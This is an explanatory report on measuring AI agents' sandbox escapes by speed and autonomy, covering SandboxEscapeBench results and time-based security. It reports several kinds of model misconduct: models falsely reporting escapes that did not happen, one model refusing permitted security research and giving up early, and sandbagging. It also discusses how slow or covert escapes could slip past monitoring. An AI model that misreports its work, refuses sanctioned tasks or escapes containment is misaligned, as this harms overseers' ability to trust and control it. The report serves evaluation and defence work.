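# Speed and autonomy as measures of AI systems' ability to defeat containment

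## What can a containment test record besides success or failure?

In AI safety and computer security, containment means the technical measures that limit which files, machines and networks an AI agent can reach. Evaluators at AI companies and government institutes test whether agents can get past those measures. The usual result is a success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an agent reached something that its isolated environment should have kept from it. The test can also record how long the agent ran, how much computation it used and whether a person helped it. These details can distinguish agents with the same success rate, such as one that gets out on its own in four minutes and one that needs four hours and an engineer's advice.

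### Agents and sandboxes

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when people connect it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes what happened, and starts again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes independence part of the definition, describing agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight".

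A model's scaffold is the software and instructions that people build around it so that it can act as an agent. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop a "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the added tools and modules. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the two words interchangeably in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which is simpler. Anthropic also points out that an agent's test score always reflects the model and scaffold together.

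An agent that can run commands can damage the machine it runs on, so evaluators put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that the commands come directly from the system under test, and that evaluators cannot predict which tools it will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. AISI is currently concerned mainly about accidental damage to infrastructure, but it increasingly runs tests that focus on escape. It classifies isolation by whether evaluators restrict the agent's tools, its access to the host machine, or its access to the network.

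In Inspect, the institute's own testing software, the model runs outside the sandbox. Inspect also runs outside it, receives the model's requests and sends the commands in. An escape in such a test therefore means that the agent's commands have reached a file, machine or network outside the sandbox, not that the model has copied itself somewhere.

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines, which differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which every program reaches the hardware. According to Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines*, a container builds on the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Containers need fewer resources, but their boundary is weaker because the programs inside share a kernel with everything else on the host. Many operators run containers inside virtual machines. AISI's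 toolkit includes a virtual-machine option for high-risk tests.

### A typical test

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of 18 escape tasks. In each task, the evaluators start a container inside a virtual machine and put a secret piece of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. The container's set-up or the software beneath it has a known weakness. The evaluators give the agent a command line inside the container and tell it where it is and that it should get out, but not which weakness is present.

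An agent that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes this arrangement as a sandbox within a sandbox.

Each model gets five attempts at each task. In the original runs, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the short chunks of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads or writes. The researchers raised the budget to 100 million for models that came out later. An attempt passes only if a program finds that the text the agent submits exactly matches the secret. The researchers also wrote a reference solution for every task to make sure it was solvable, and read the records of successful escapes to check that the agent had used the intended weakness rather than an accidental one.

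The token budget is the only time pressure on the agent. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it, and it has no need to hide. These choices are reasonable for a test that aims to isolate one ability, but they also mean that an agent that escapes clumsily just before its budget runs out gets the same mark as one that escapes almost immediately.

Tests usually already produce the evidence needed to tell those two agents apart. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome of an attempt, which is the final state of the environment, from the transcript, which is the full record of the model's outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. Its sample test specifications log the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, along with how quickly the model began to respond, how fast it wrote and when it finished. In a containment test, the outcome determines success or failure, and the transcript and its timings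 would provide most of the information about speed and autonomy.

### One attempt or several

A model's output varies between runs, so an agent may fail a task on Monday and pass it on Tuesday. Suppose that an agent escapes in 30% of its attempts at some task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17%. The chance of at least one escape in five attempts is therefore about 83%. For a per-attempt success rate p and k attempts, the formula is

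1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. Anthropic contrasts it with the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. Anthropic recommends pass@k where a single success is enough, which seems to be true of escaping a sandbox. But pass@k is a good fit only if failed attempts have no consequences for the agent. If a failed attempt raises an alarm and someone shuts the agent down, the per-attempt rate is closer to the real risk.

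The formula can also mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent always solves three of ten tasks and never solves the other seven. Its average is again 30%, but five attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt does. Real results lie between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that on METR's own, mostly software-related tasks, a given agent always completes some, never completes others, and has varying results on the rest. Readers therefore need the results for each task, not just a published average, to work out pass@k.

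Five attempts is also a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about one time in six, and even one with a true rate of 45% will do so about 5% of the time. Marchand and colleagues pool attempts at tasks of similar difficulty and report a 95% confidence interval. Pooling improves the estimate of the group's average, but the success rate on each task remains uncertain.

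### Four meanings of speed

People call all the figures in the following invented example "speed", though they can change independently. A model takes nine minutes to complete a task that would take a security professional an hour. It uses 600,000 tokens, which cost two dollars. The same developer's previous model, four months older, could not do the task at all.

The hour here measures how long a skilled person takes to do the task, or would take by an expert's estimate, not how fast the model works. SandboxEscapeBench's difficulty ratings, from 1 to 5, are likewise based on how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need. One expert made the ratings and two others checked them. METR's time horizon also measures difficulty. It is the length, in human time, of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. METR has had to explain that a two-hour horizon does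 not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

The nine minutes are elapsed time, which is what most people mean by speed but is the hardest measure to compare. METR does not publish it because it varies greatly with the company that serves the model and the exact agent set-up. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that its staff have seen pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because response times change with traffic, although they have not measured the effect. If a test has a time limit, slow servers can cause attempts to fail. Anthropic considers two agents with different time limits and computing resources to be taking different tests. An elapsed time is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the hardware and service behind it.

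Token counts are easier to compare across laboratories, because a run uses the same number of tokens on a slow server as on a fast one. They also let evaluators calculate success rates at many token budgets from one set of runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of a joint testing exercise, describes how evaluators record whether each run succeeded and how many tokens it used. A run that succeeded after 400,000 tokens counts as a success at every budget from 400,000 upwards and as a failure at every smaller one, so the evaluators can plot the success rate against the budget. Marchand and colleagues do the same for container escapes. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not hold if the agent can see its limit and plan around it.

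The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens the model uses, but the price per token varies. Developers set their own prices, with separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes and text stored from earlier steps. Marchand and colleagues therefore plot success against both tokens and cost. Their cost curves end at different amounts for different models because 2.5 million tokens cost more on some models than on others.

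The four months in the example refer to the pace of improvement from one model to the next, not to any single run. An evaluator can measure that pace only by giving the same test to a series of models and comparing their scores by release date. A model can take a long time to finish the test and still belong to a series that improves quickly. The test conditions also need to stay the same, because if the token budget or the scaffold changes between models, part of the apparent improvement comes from that change.

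### Help before the attempt and during it

People can help an agent before or during an attempt, but only help during the attempt bears on its autonomy in the test. Beforehand, they build the scaffold, write the prompts, choose the tools and set the token budget. Evaluators call this work elicitation when its purpose is to get a model to show its full ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as a guard against underestimating what people could do with a model. If evaluators do too little of it, a weak score may reflect a poor set-up.

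Regulation also covers elicitation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines it as technical work to systematically enhance a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of what it can probably do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code calls for developers to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and its examples of elicitation range from extra computing time to further training. METR separates elicitation from measurement. Its staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

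In a containment test, autonomy is the degree to which a model finishes the task without a person helping during the attempt, for example by suggesting a next step, correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact. Reid and colleagues define autonomy a little differently, as the degree to which an agent can decide on and carry out actions independently, and they mention approval checkpoints, where the agent has to wait for a person's permission. A checkpoint reduces autonomy in their sense even if the person approves every step and adds no knowledge, so a tally of human interventions needs to count approvals separately from advice.

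Some help makes it unclear whether a run should count as autonomous. In one variant of their test, Marchand and colleagues tell the agent at the start which weakness is present. Nobody intervenes after that, so the run is fully autonomous in the narrow sense, but the agent does not have to find the weakness itself. An autonomy figure means little unless the evaluator also reports what the agent knew at the start.

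### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity is how often it does something without being asked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities more broadly as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capability they take a standard curve from educational testing. The probability that a system of ability θ succeeds at an item of difficulty b is

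1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how steeply the curve rises. At θ = b the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities do not work like that, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which produces a band of propensities within which success is likely.

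Marchand and colleagues tell the agent to escape, so their test measures how often it can. To measure how often it would leave a sandbox unasked, an evaluator would have to give it an ordinary task, leave a way out within reach and say nothing about using it. If the agent doesn't escape, it may lack either the tendency or the ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address the same ambiguity by making their propensity items easy, so that a wrong choice is more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of skill.

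A model can also fail a containment test despite having the ability to escape. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes having an ability from displaying it. A model that refuses the task, or that performs below its ability (which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging), will score low for reasons unrelated to skill. A recorded escape is therefore better evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. Timings are limited in a similar way. A nine-minute escape shows that the model can get out in nine minutes with the scaffold it was given, but not whether it could get out in three with a better one.

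## Why would speed and autonomy matter if the model gets out either way?

Speed matters because an agent that takes four hours to escape the sandbox gives other people more time to notice and cut it off than one that escapes in nine minutes, though this helps only if someone is watching. Autonomy matters because skilled people are scarce, which limits how often an attack that needs their help can happen, and because a person who takes part in an attempt may be able to stop it.

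### Safes rated in minutes

Even the best safe can eventually be opened. According to Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, safes differ "not by whether they can be penetrated" but by how much time and what resources a burglar would need, and how much evidence the burglary would leave.

UL (2009), a product-testing organisation, includes the length of the test attack in the names of its safe classes, which run from TL-15 (tools, 15 minutes) to TXTL-60X6 (torches, explosives and tools, 60 minutes, on all six sides). According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test, and the clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. The jewellery trade magazine JCK reports that insurers rely on the results.

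Some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet Blaze thinks that opening one outside a laboratory may take an hour or more. A rating also depends on what the testers assume about the burglar. Blaze warns against reading it as a guaranteed minimum, because a better tool could appear after the test and cut the time.

Computer security researchers have also tried to account for the attacker's skill in their estimates. The 2019 survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* describes a model that estimates the mean time to compromise a system separately for attackers at three skill levels. According to the survey, that time matters because attackers are less likely to pursue a target that costs them more, and because a longer attack with more steps gives defenders more chances to detect it. By contrast, Zhang (2026) argues in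 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that assessments of AI models routinely leave assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent.

Sandboxes differ from safes in that the second break-in can be much faster than the first. Drilling through a steel door takes about as long each time, but an agent may spend much of its time finding a weakness, and an agent that already knows the weakness can skip that part. A sandbox that held for four hours on Monday might last a minute on Tuesday if Monday's agent left notes for the next one. An escape time therefore applies only to agents that start with the same knowledge.

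### Protection, detection and response

Minutes of protection are useful only in comparison with how long the guards take. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, turned that comparison into a rule for computer networks, which he calls time-based security. Schwartau, in *Analogue Network Security*, dates the original model to 1994 and presents it alongside safe ratings. In an article for Times Higher Education, he states the rule that protection must last longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it:

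P > D + R,

where P is protection time, D is detection time and R is response time. Peer to Peer (2025), a legal-technology magazine, gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to respond. By the rule, the vault has to hold for more than seven minutes.

Schwartau considered protection harder to measure than detection or reaction, and he recommended speeding up those two to rely less on protection. Nobody monitors the agent in the containment test by Marchand and colleagues, so the test covers only protection. Schneier (2014) writes in *The Future of Incident Response* that the security industry concentrated on protection in the 1990s, then took up detection around 2000 and response in the 2010s.

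Suppose that a monitor raises an alarm four minutes after an agent starts trying to leave its sandbox, and that the staff on duty need six more minutes to check the alarm and shut the agent down. The sandbox then has to hold for more than ten minutes. If an agent needs 45 minutes to escape, the staff can shut it down with 35 minutes to spare. A newer agent that needs only seven minutes gets out three minutes before the staff act. An unmonitored pass-or-fail test would record a success for both agents, even though the same safeguards stop the first and not the second.

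The alarm could also come later than four minutes. Nuclear security designers account for this by working backwards from the end of the attack. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, defines the critical detection point as the last point on the attacker's path at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. With a six-minute response, that point comes 39 minutes into the slow agent's attempt and one minute into the fast agent's.

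### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

Security companies publish two measures that correspond roughly to the two sides of the inequality. Breakout time corresponds to the attacker's side. CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the time between an intruder's first access and their movement onto another system. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access.

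Defenders track dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, based on investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network devices that lack the usual monitoring.

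Neither figure measures the speed of AI agents. CrowdStrike links the faster breakouts to attackers' use of AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Some of the acceleration comes from changes in how criminal groups work together. One group often breaks in and then hands its access to another, and the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in.

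The two measures also weaken the case for speed, because it makes little difference whether an intruder took 29 minutes or 48 to reach a second machine if nobody notices them for 14 days. The dwell time is nearly 700 times the breakout time, though the comparison is rough, since the companies investigate different incidents and one figure is a mean while the other is a median.

### When speed makes little difference

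The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, written for nuclear sites, gives the general rule that delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. By that rule, there is no case for measuring speed when an operator runs agents without monitoring them. Four hours of delay then help no more than four minutes, and the success rate is what matters. Nearly the same is true when the operator doesn't read the logs until the next morning.

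Monitoring can also miss an agent that works slowly. Kutscher contrasts criminals, who aim for immediate impact, with spies, who aim to stay. Some espionage intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, so organisations that kept their logs for only 90 days could not tell how the intruder had got in. An agent that spread its escape over a week of ordinary-looking work could likewise be more dangerous than one that rushed, but a ranking by elapsed time would rate it as less dangerous.

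Safe specialists avoid part of this problem by also classifying attacks by the evidence they leave. Blaze distinguishes forced entry, which is obvious afterwards, from covert entry, which only an expert inspection might reveal, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no evidence. Elapsed time doesn't indicate how much evidence an attack leaves. The objection limits what a timing can show, but time still matters for attempts a monitor catches.

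Acting quickly may even make an agent easier to detect. An agent that tries hundreds of commands in two minutes and fails may set off every alarm its operator has, while a patient agent succeeds without setting off any. Escape times can be meaningfully compared only between successful attempts, and even then they don't measure how visible each attempt was. Counting actions doesn't measure visibility either. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that the "many thousands of actions" in one July 2026 breach describe the volume of activity, not how often a defender would detect it.

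Other harms happen too quickly for anyone to prevent them after the escape. If an agent's first act outside the sandbox is to publish a password or delete the only copy of a file, cutting it off a minute later does not undo the damage. If the escape attempt is slow enough, someone may still be able to stop it before the agent gets out. If the whole attempt takes seconds, people cannot respond in time, and the operator has to rely on prevention or an automatic shut-off. There is then no reason to keep timing models to plan a human response, because one measurement is enough to establish that people are too slow, and further gains in the models' speed would not change the plan.

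### Faster defence

The response does not have to wait for a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions a machine may take at once, choosing actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough. Pausing a sandbox would often qualify. In the example above, an automatic pause one minute after the alarm cuts the total time for detection and response from ten minutes to five, so the agent that needs seven minutes no longer gets out. However, every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

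According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), many security teams have automated detection and scripted reactions but not higher-level decisions, which was sound while attacks moved at human speed.

Faster defence may also fail to cancel out faster attack. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which new weaknesses keep appearing and defenders patch them. With the model's illustrative inputs, the expected attack surface, meaning the weaknesses open to attackers at a given moment, is about 42%, and attackers carry out 2.06 successful exploits per unit of time. If AI makes both sides four times faster, the attack surface stays the same but the exploits quadruple to 8.24. If only the attackers speed up, the attack surface rises to about 81% and the exploits to 13.23.

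Nobody has yet properly compared how fast attackers and defenders work. Siddik accepts that rapid automated action can leave people less time to respond, but finds no common measure of the two speeds and no measured advantage for either side.

### What human help limits

Attacks that need skilled attention for every victim tend to reach few victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* contrasts them with scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people are attacked and reach orders of magnitude more people. An autonomous agent could make attacks that now need skilled attention more scalable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of a cyberattack have needed skilled operators and that AI labour could remove this limit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents can probe thousands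 of targets at almost no extra cost, so attackers can tolerate a low success rate.

Speed and autonomy can greatly increase the odds that a model gets out. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success. If an expert has to spend an hour helping with each attempt, the agent might make eight in a day, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%. If the agent needs no help and makes 200 attempts, the chance rises to 98%, provided that the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences.

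Failures often have consequences, and specialists disagree about how much they matter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' arguments about whether AI would lead each attacker to make more attempts per year. Some expected more attempts because AI speeds up the slowest technical stages. Others replied that every extra attempt risks detection and that people still have to check the AI's output. For less capable systems, the experts moderately agreed that attempts would increase, but only to a limited extent. For the most capable systems, they disagreed about whether technical speed or the need to stay hidden would limit the number of attempts.

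The second view can be strong. Suppose each attempt in the example instead has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the whole campaign, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the agent makes its attempts one after another, its chance of succeeding before the first alarm cannot exceed 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%, however many it makes. If it makes all 200 at once, some may succeed before anyone responds to the first alarm, so speed matters here as well. The objection therefore largely defeats the labour argument where one alarm quickly stops every copy of the agent, but it is much weaker where the operator shuts down one sandbox and leaves hundreds of others running.

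The labour argument is also mainly about people who use agents to attack someone else. A company's own agents need no attacker to launch them, and their opportunities to escape depend on how many runs the company starts.

Whether a person in the loop would stop an attempt depends on whose side they are on. *BlueSTAR* recounts a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work and human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points. Those operators were the attackers, who could slow the campaign down but had no reason to halt it. An engineer who approves an agent's actions inside a company would have reason to stop an attempt, so losing that kind of human involvement removes a safeguard.

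Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls approval of each action theatre when decisions have to come faster than anyone can be consulted, and expects organisations to end up removing it. So a record that a person approved every step does not show that the person could have prevented the escape.

Autonomy is also evidence of reliability. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that no end-to-end AI attacks had been reported partly because agents often lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The July 2026 breach was such an attack, but their reasoning still holds for weaker agents. If an agent succeeds only when an engineer corrects it, recording just the success would hide that fault.

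### When every model passes

Finally, once every model passes a test, the pass rate no longer distinguishes them, but how long they take and how much help they need still may. Similarly, a test with no time limit couldn't distinguish between safes, because every safe would fail it. AISI already finds that leading models can reliably manage the easier kinds of sandbox escape.

Evaluators could instead write harder tasks, which would separate the models again without any timing. That would be enough to rank models by skill, but it would not tell an operator whose sandbox resembles the easier tasks how quickly to respond. Only some differences in speed are useful to that operator. If responding takes ten minutes, the operator can stop an agent that needs 45 minutes to escape but not one that needs seven, and a further fall to five minutes changes very little.

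## What have published containment tests found?

The most detailed public results come from SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and UK AISI released in March 2026. In the first tests, the best models escaped in about half of their attempts. The researchers then tested several newer models, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at least once on every task. The results include detailed data on how much text the models needed and how hard the tasks would be for people, but little on how much time the escapes took.

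### Five levels of difficulty

Marchand and colleagues sort the 18 tasks into five levels, with three tasks each at levels 1, 2 and 5, seven at level 3 and two at level 4. They estimate that a professional would need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task, ten to thirty minutes for a level 2 task, and one to two hours for a level 5 task. They assume the professional knows the goal is to escape, can look things up online and takes a fairly direct route. The models had a network connection but no search tool.

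The levels do not follow the time estimates exactly, because they also depend on the kind of work. Three of the level 3 tasks are estimated to take one to two hours, as long as the longest tasks at level 5, while both level 4 tasks are estimated to take about an hour or less. A level 3 score can therefore represent anything from half an hour to two hours of skilled work.

Two more experts rated all the tasks without seeing the first expert's ratings. The researchers measured the agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha:

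α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement they observed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Their result was 0.816, so the experts disagreed about 18% as much as they would have by chance.

The three experts largely agreed on the order of the tasks by difficulty, but any two of them gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks. Most differences were of one level, and none exceeded two. All three put the same three tasks at level 1. They agreed much less about the two level 4 tasks. The second expert placed both at level 3, and the third placed one there. The ratings therefore separate easy tasks from hard ones reliably, but the experts disagreed about where level 3 ends and level 4 begins.

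### The first results

The first round covered nine models, with five attempts planned at each of 18 tasks, or 90 per model. The researchers obtained 803 of the 810 planned attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 40% to 60%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% (39% to 59%). OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% (19% to 37%), and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in 18% (11% to 27%).

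GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in every attempt at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes that UK AISI says easily arise in developers' tools and fast-moving prototypes. At level 3, both models escaped in 40% of attempts (26% to 56%). Marchand and colleagues report no escapes at levels 4 and 5.

Both models succeeded in at least four out of five attempts at the same three level 3 tasks and never at the other four, so the 40% does not describe their chance at each task. Retrying would have barely raised their success rate, and an operator whose sandbox had one of those three weaknesses should have expected either model to get out nearly every time. The human time estimates do not explain which tasks the models could do. Two of the three they solved have estimates of one to two hours, while three of the four they never solved have estimates of an hour or less.

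The zeros at the top levels are also weaker evidence than they look. With the researchers' method (the Wilson interval), if a model fails all n of its attempts, the upper end of the 95% interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

All ten attempts at level 4 and all 15 at level 5 failed, but with so few attempts, the true success rates could still be as high as 28% and 20%, respectively.

### What extra tokens buy

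Success rose with the number of tokens the models could use, and the rise was roughly log-linear. Multiplying the budget by ten added about the same number of percentage points each time:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(T),

where T is the token budget, b is the gain from each tenfold increase and a sets the starting height. Suppose that b is ten points and a model escapes in 20% of attempts with 25,000 tokens. It would then reach 30% with 250,000 and 40% with 2.5 million. The first ten points cost 225,000 extra tokens and the next ten cost 2.25 million.

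The line describes an average over many tasks, but on a single task a model can go abruptly from failing to passing once it has enough tokens for the necessary steps. If three tasks need 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million tokens, the model passes them one at a time as its token budget grows, and the average success rate rises evenly on a logarithmic scale. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a lack of escapes at, say, 100,000 tokens that a model can't exploit a weakness.

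The researchers also looked at whether a fixed budget is better spent on one long attempt or several short ones. On some tasks the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that an attempt has to reach a certain length to succeed and that splitting the budget into shorter attempts would waste it. On others the successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts might do better than one long one. Many attempts cost about a dollar at the prices of the time, so cost would have been little obstacle to trying again.

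### Finding a weakness and using it

To separate finding a weakness from using it, Marchand and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 again with the weakness revealed at the start. If this hint helps only with the finding, then

P(escape without a hint) = P(finding the weakness) × P(escape with a hint).

Below 100,000 tokens, hints made both models succeed much sooner, so finding a weakness seems to take up much of an agent's early effort. This supports the earlier point that an agent that already knows how to escape a sandbox may do so much faster.

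With larger budgets, hints affected the two models differently. On hard tasks, they roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate and greatly reduced the number of tokens it needed. By the formula, Opus 4.5 found the weakness about half the time without a hint. Hints hardly changed GPT-5's results, which by the same reasoning would mean that it nearly always found the weakness eventually and that its failures came mostly from being unable to use it.

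The researchers suggest a different explanation for GPT-5. It may learn things about its surroundings by exploring without a hint that help it later, and a hint may narrow its search too soon. If so, the hint changes both abilities and the formula no longer separates them. Two models and five attempts per task are too few to tell which explanation is right, though the early speed-up appeared in both models.

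### Models that stopped trying

GPT-5.2 scored 23 points lower than GPT-5, although it was newer. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but unwillingness seems to be at least part of the cause, judging by their records. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply. About 46% of its attempts contained wording typical of a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before running out of tokens, regularly after 20 to 30 commands, and declared the task impossible or beyond its abilities.

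The short prompt presented the work as permitted security research, and the researchers made no special effort to overcome refusals. Better elicitation might have raised GPT-5.2's score considerably. It would probably have helped Haiku 4.5 less, since that model almost never refused and kept working until its tokens ran out, but still succeeded in only 18% of attempts. The two models' low scores seem to have different causes, which pass-or-fail scoring does not show.

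No person helped during any attempt, but whenever a model wrote a message without using a tool, an automatic reply told it to go on to the next step. An agent in ordinary use might have stopped at that point. GPT-5.2 received hundreds of these replies per failed attempt, while the Claude models in the first round needed none. Anyone comparing the models' autonomy would have to decide whether a run with hundreds of these replies counts as fully independent.

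Some models also reported escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did so in 67%. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt, and 94 in one case. These errors did not affect the scores, but they would make escape times wrong if the clock stopped when the model reported success.

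### "Saturated" within months

Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, saturates the public benchmark with a score of 100%. They give a score of 56% for Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months earlier, on 24 November 2025. By comparison, scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition exercises, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

The 100% for Mythos Preview is the share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once in five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 84%. The 56% for Opus 4.5 is the right figure to compare with that 100%, because it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). The paper, however, calls the 56% a share of samples, meaning attempts. It also gives 49% and 52% for Opus 4.5. The detailed results show 44 successes in 84 completed attempts, which is 52%. Dividing 44 by the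 90 planned attempts gives 49%, so the difference between these two figures may come from interrupted runs.

The table below uses the detailed results. They include two successes by Opus 4.5 at level 5, where the main text reports none.

| Model | Token budget | Successful attempts (95% interval) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% (39–60%) | 41% | 0% | 0% | 9 of 18 |
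| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% (42–63%) | 41% | 0% | 14% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% (54–74%) | 66% | 0% | 47% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% (55–75%) | 69% | 0% | 33% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% (57–77%) | 71% | 0% | 47% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% (76–91%) | 86% | 30% | 87% | 18 of 18 |

If the score is the number of tasks solved at least once, the test is saturated, since no later model can beat 18 out of 18. The success rate per attempt still had room to rise above 84%, and it could distinguish Mythos Preview from the other three new models, but not those three from one another.

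The perfect score was also partly luck. Mythos Preview succeeded in one of five attempts on one level 4 task and two of five on the other. If its true success rate on every task equalled the observed rate, its chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 67% on the first of these tasks and 92% on the second. Multiplying the chances for all 18 tasks gives about a 60% chance that a repeat of the whole test would produce another perfect score.

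The larger token budget makes the comparison between generations harder to interpret. The new models had 40 times as many tokens as the old ones, which is about 1.6 tenfold increases. In the invented example above, where each tenfold increase adds ten points, the larger budget alone would add 16 points. Opus 4.5 usually worked until its tokens ran out, so it might well have solved more with 100 million. GPT-5.2 usually stopped before its tokens ran out, so it would probably have gained less. But the budget cannot explain why Mythos Preview did better than three other models that had the same 100 million tokens, or why none of those three solved a level 4 task.

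Oddly, all four new models did better at level 5 than at level 4. One level had two tasks and the other had three, so this could be an accident of which tasks the researchers chose. It could also mean that tasks that take people longer are not always harder for a model.

The saturation result covers only the public tasks, all of which rely on already documented weaknesses. A model can do well on them partly by recalling what it has read, which is a different ability from discovering an unknown weakness. UK AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, and a perfect score on the public tasks does not imply a perfect score on the private ones.

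### Crashed sandboxes

In the longer runs, the new models sometimes broke the sandbox they were trying to escape, so that it stopped responding and the agent could do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

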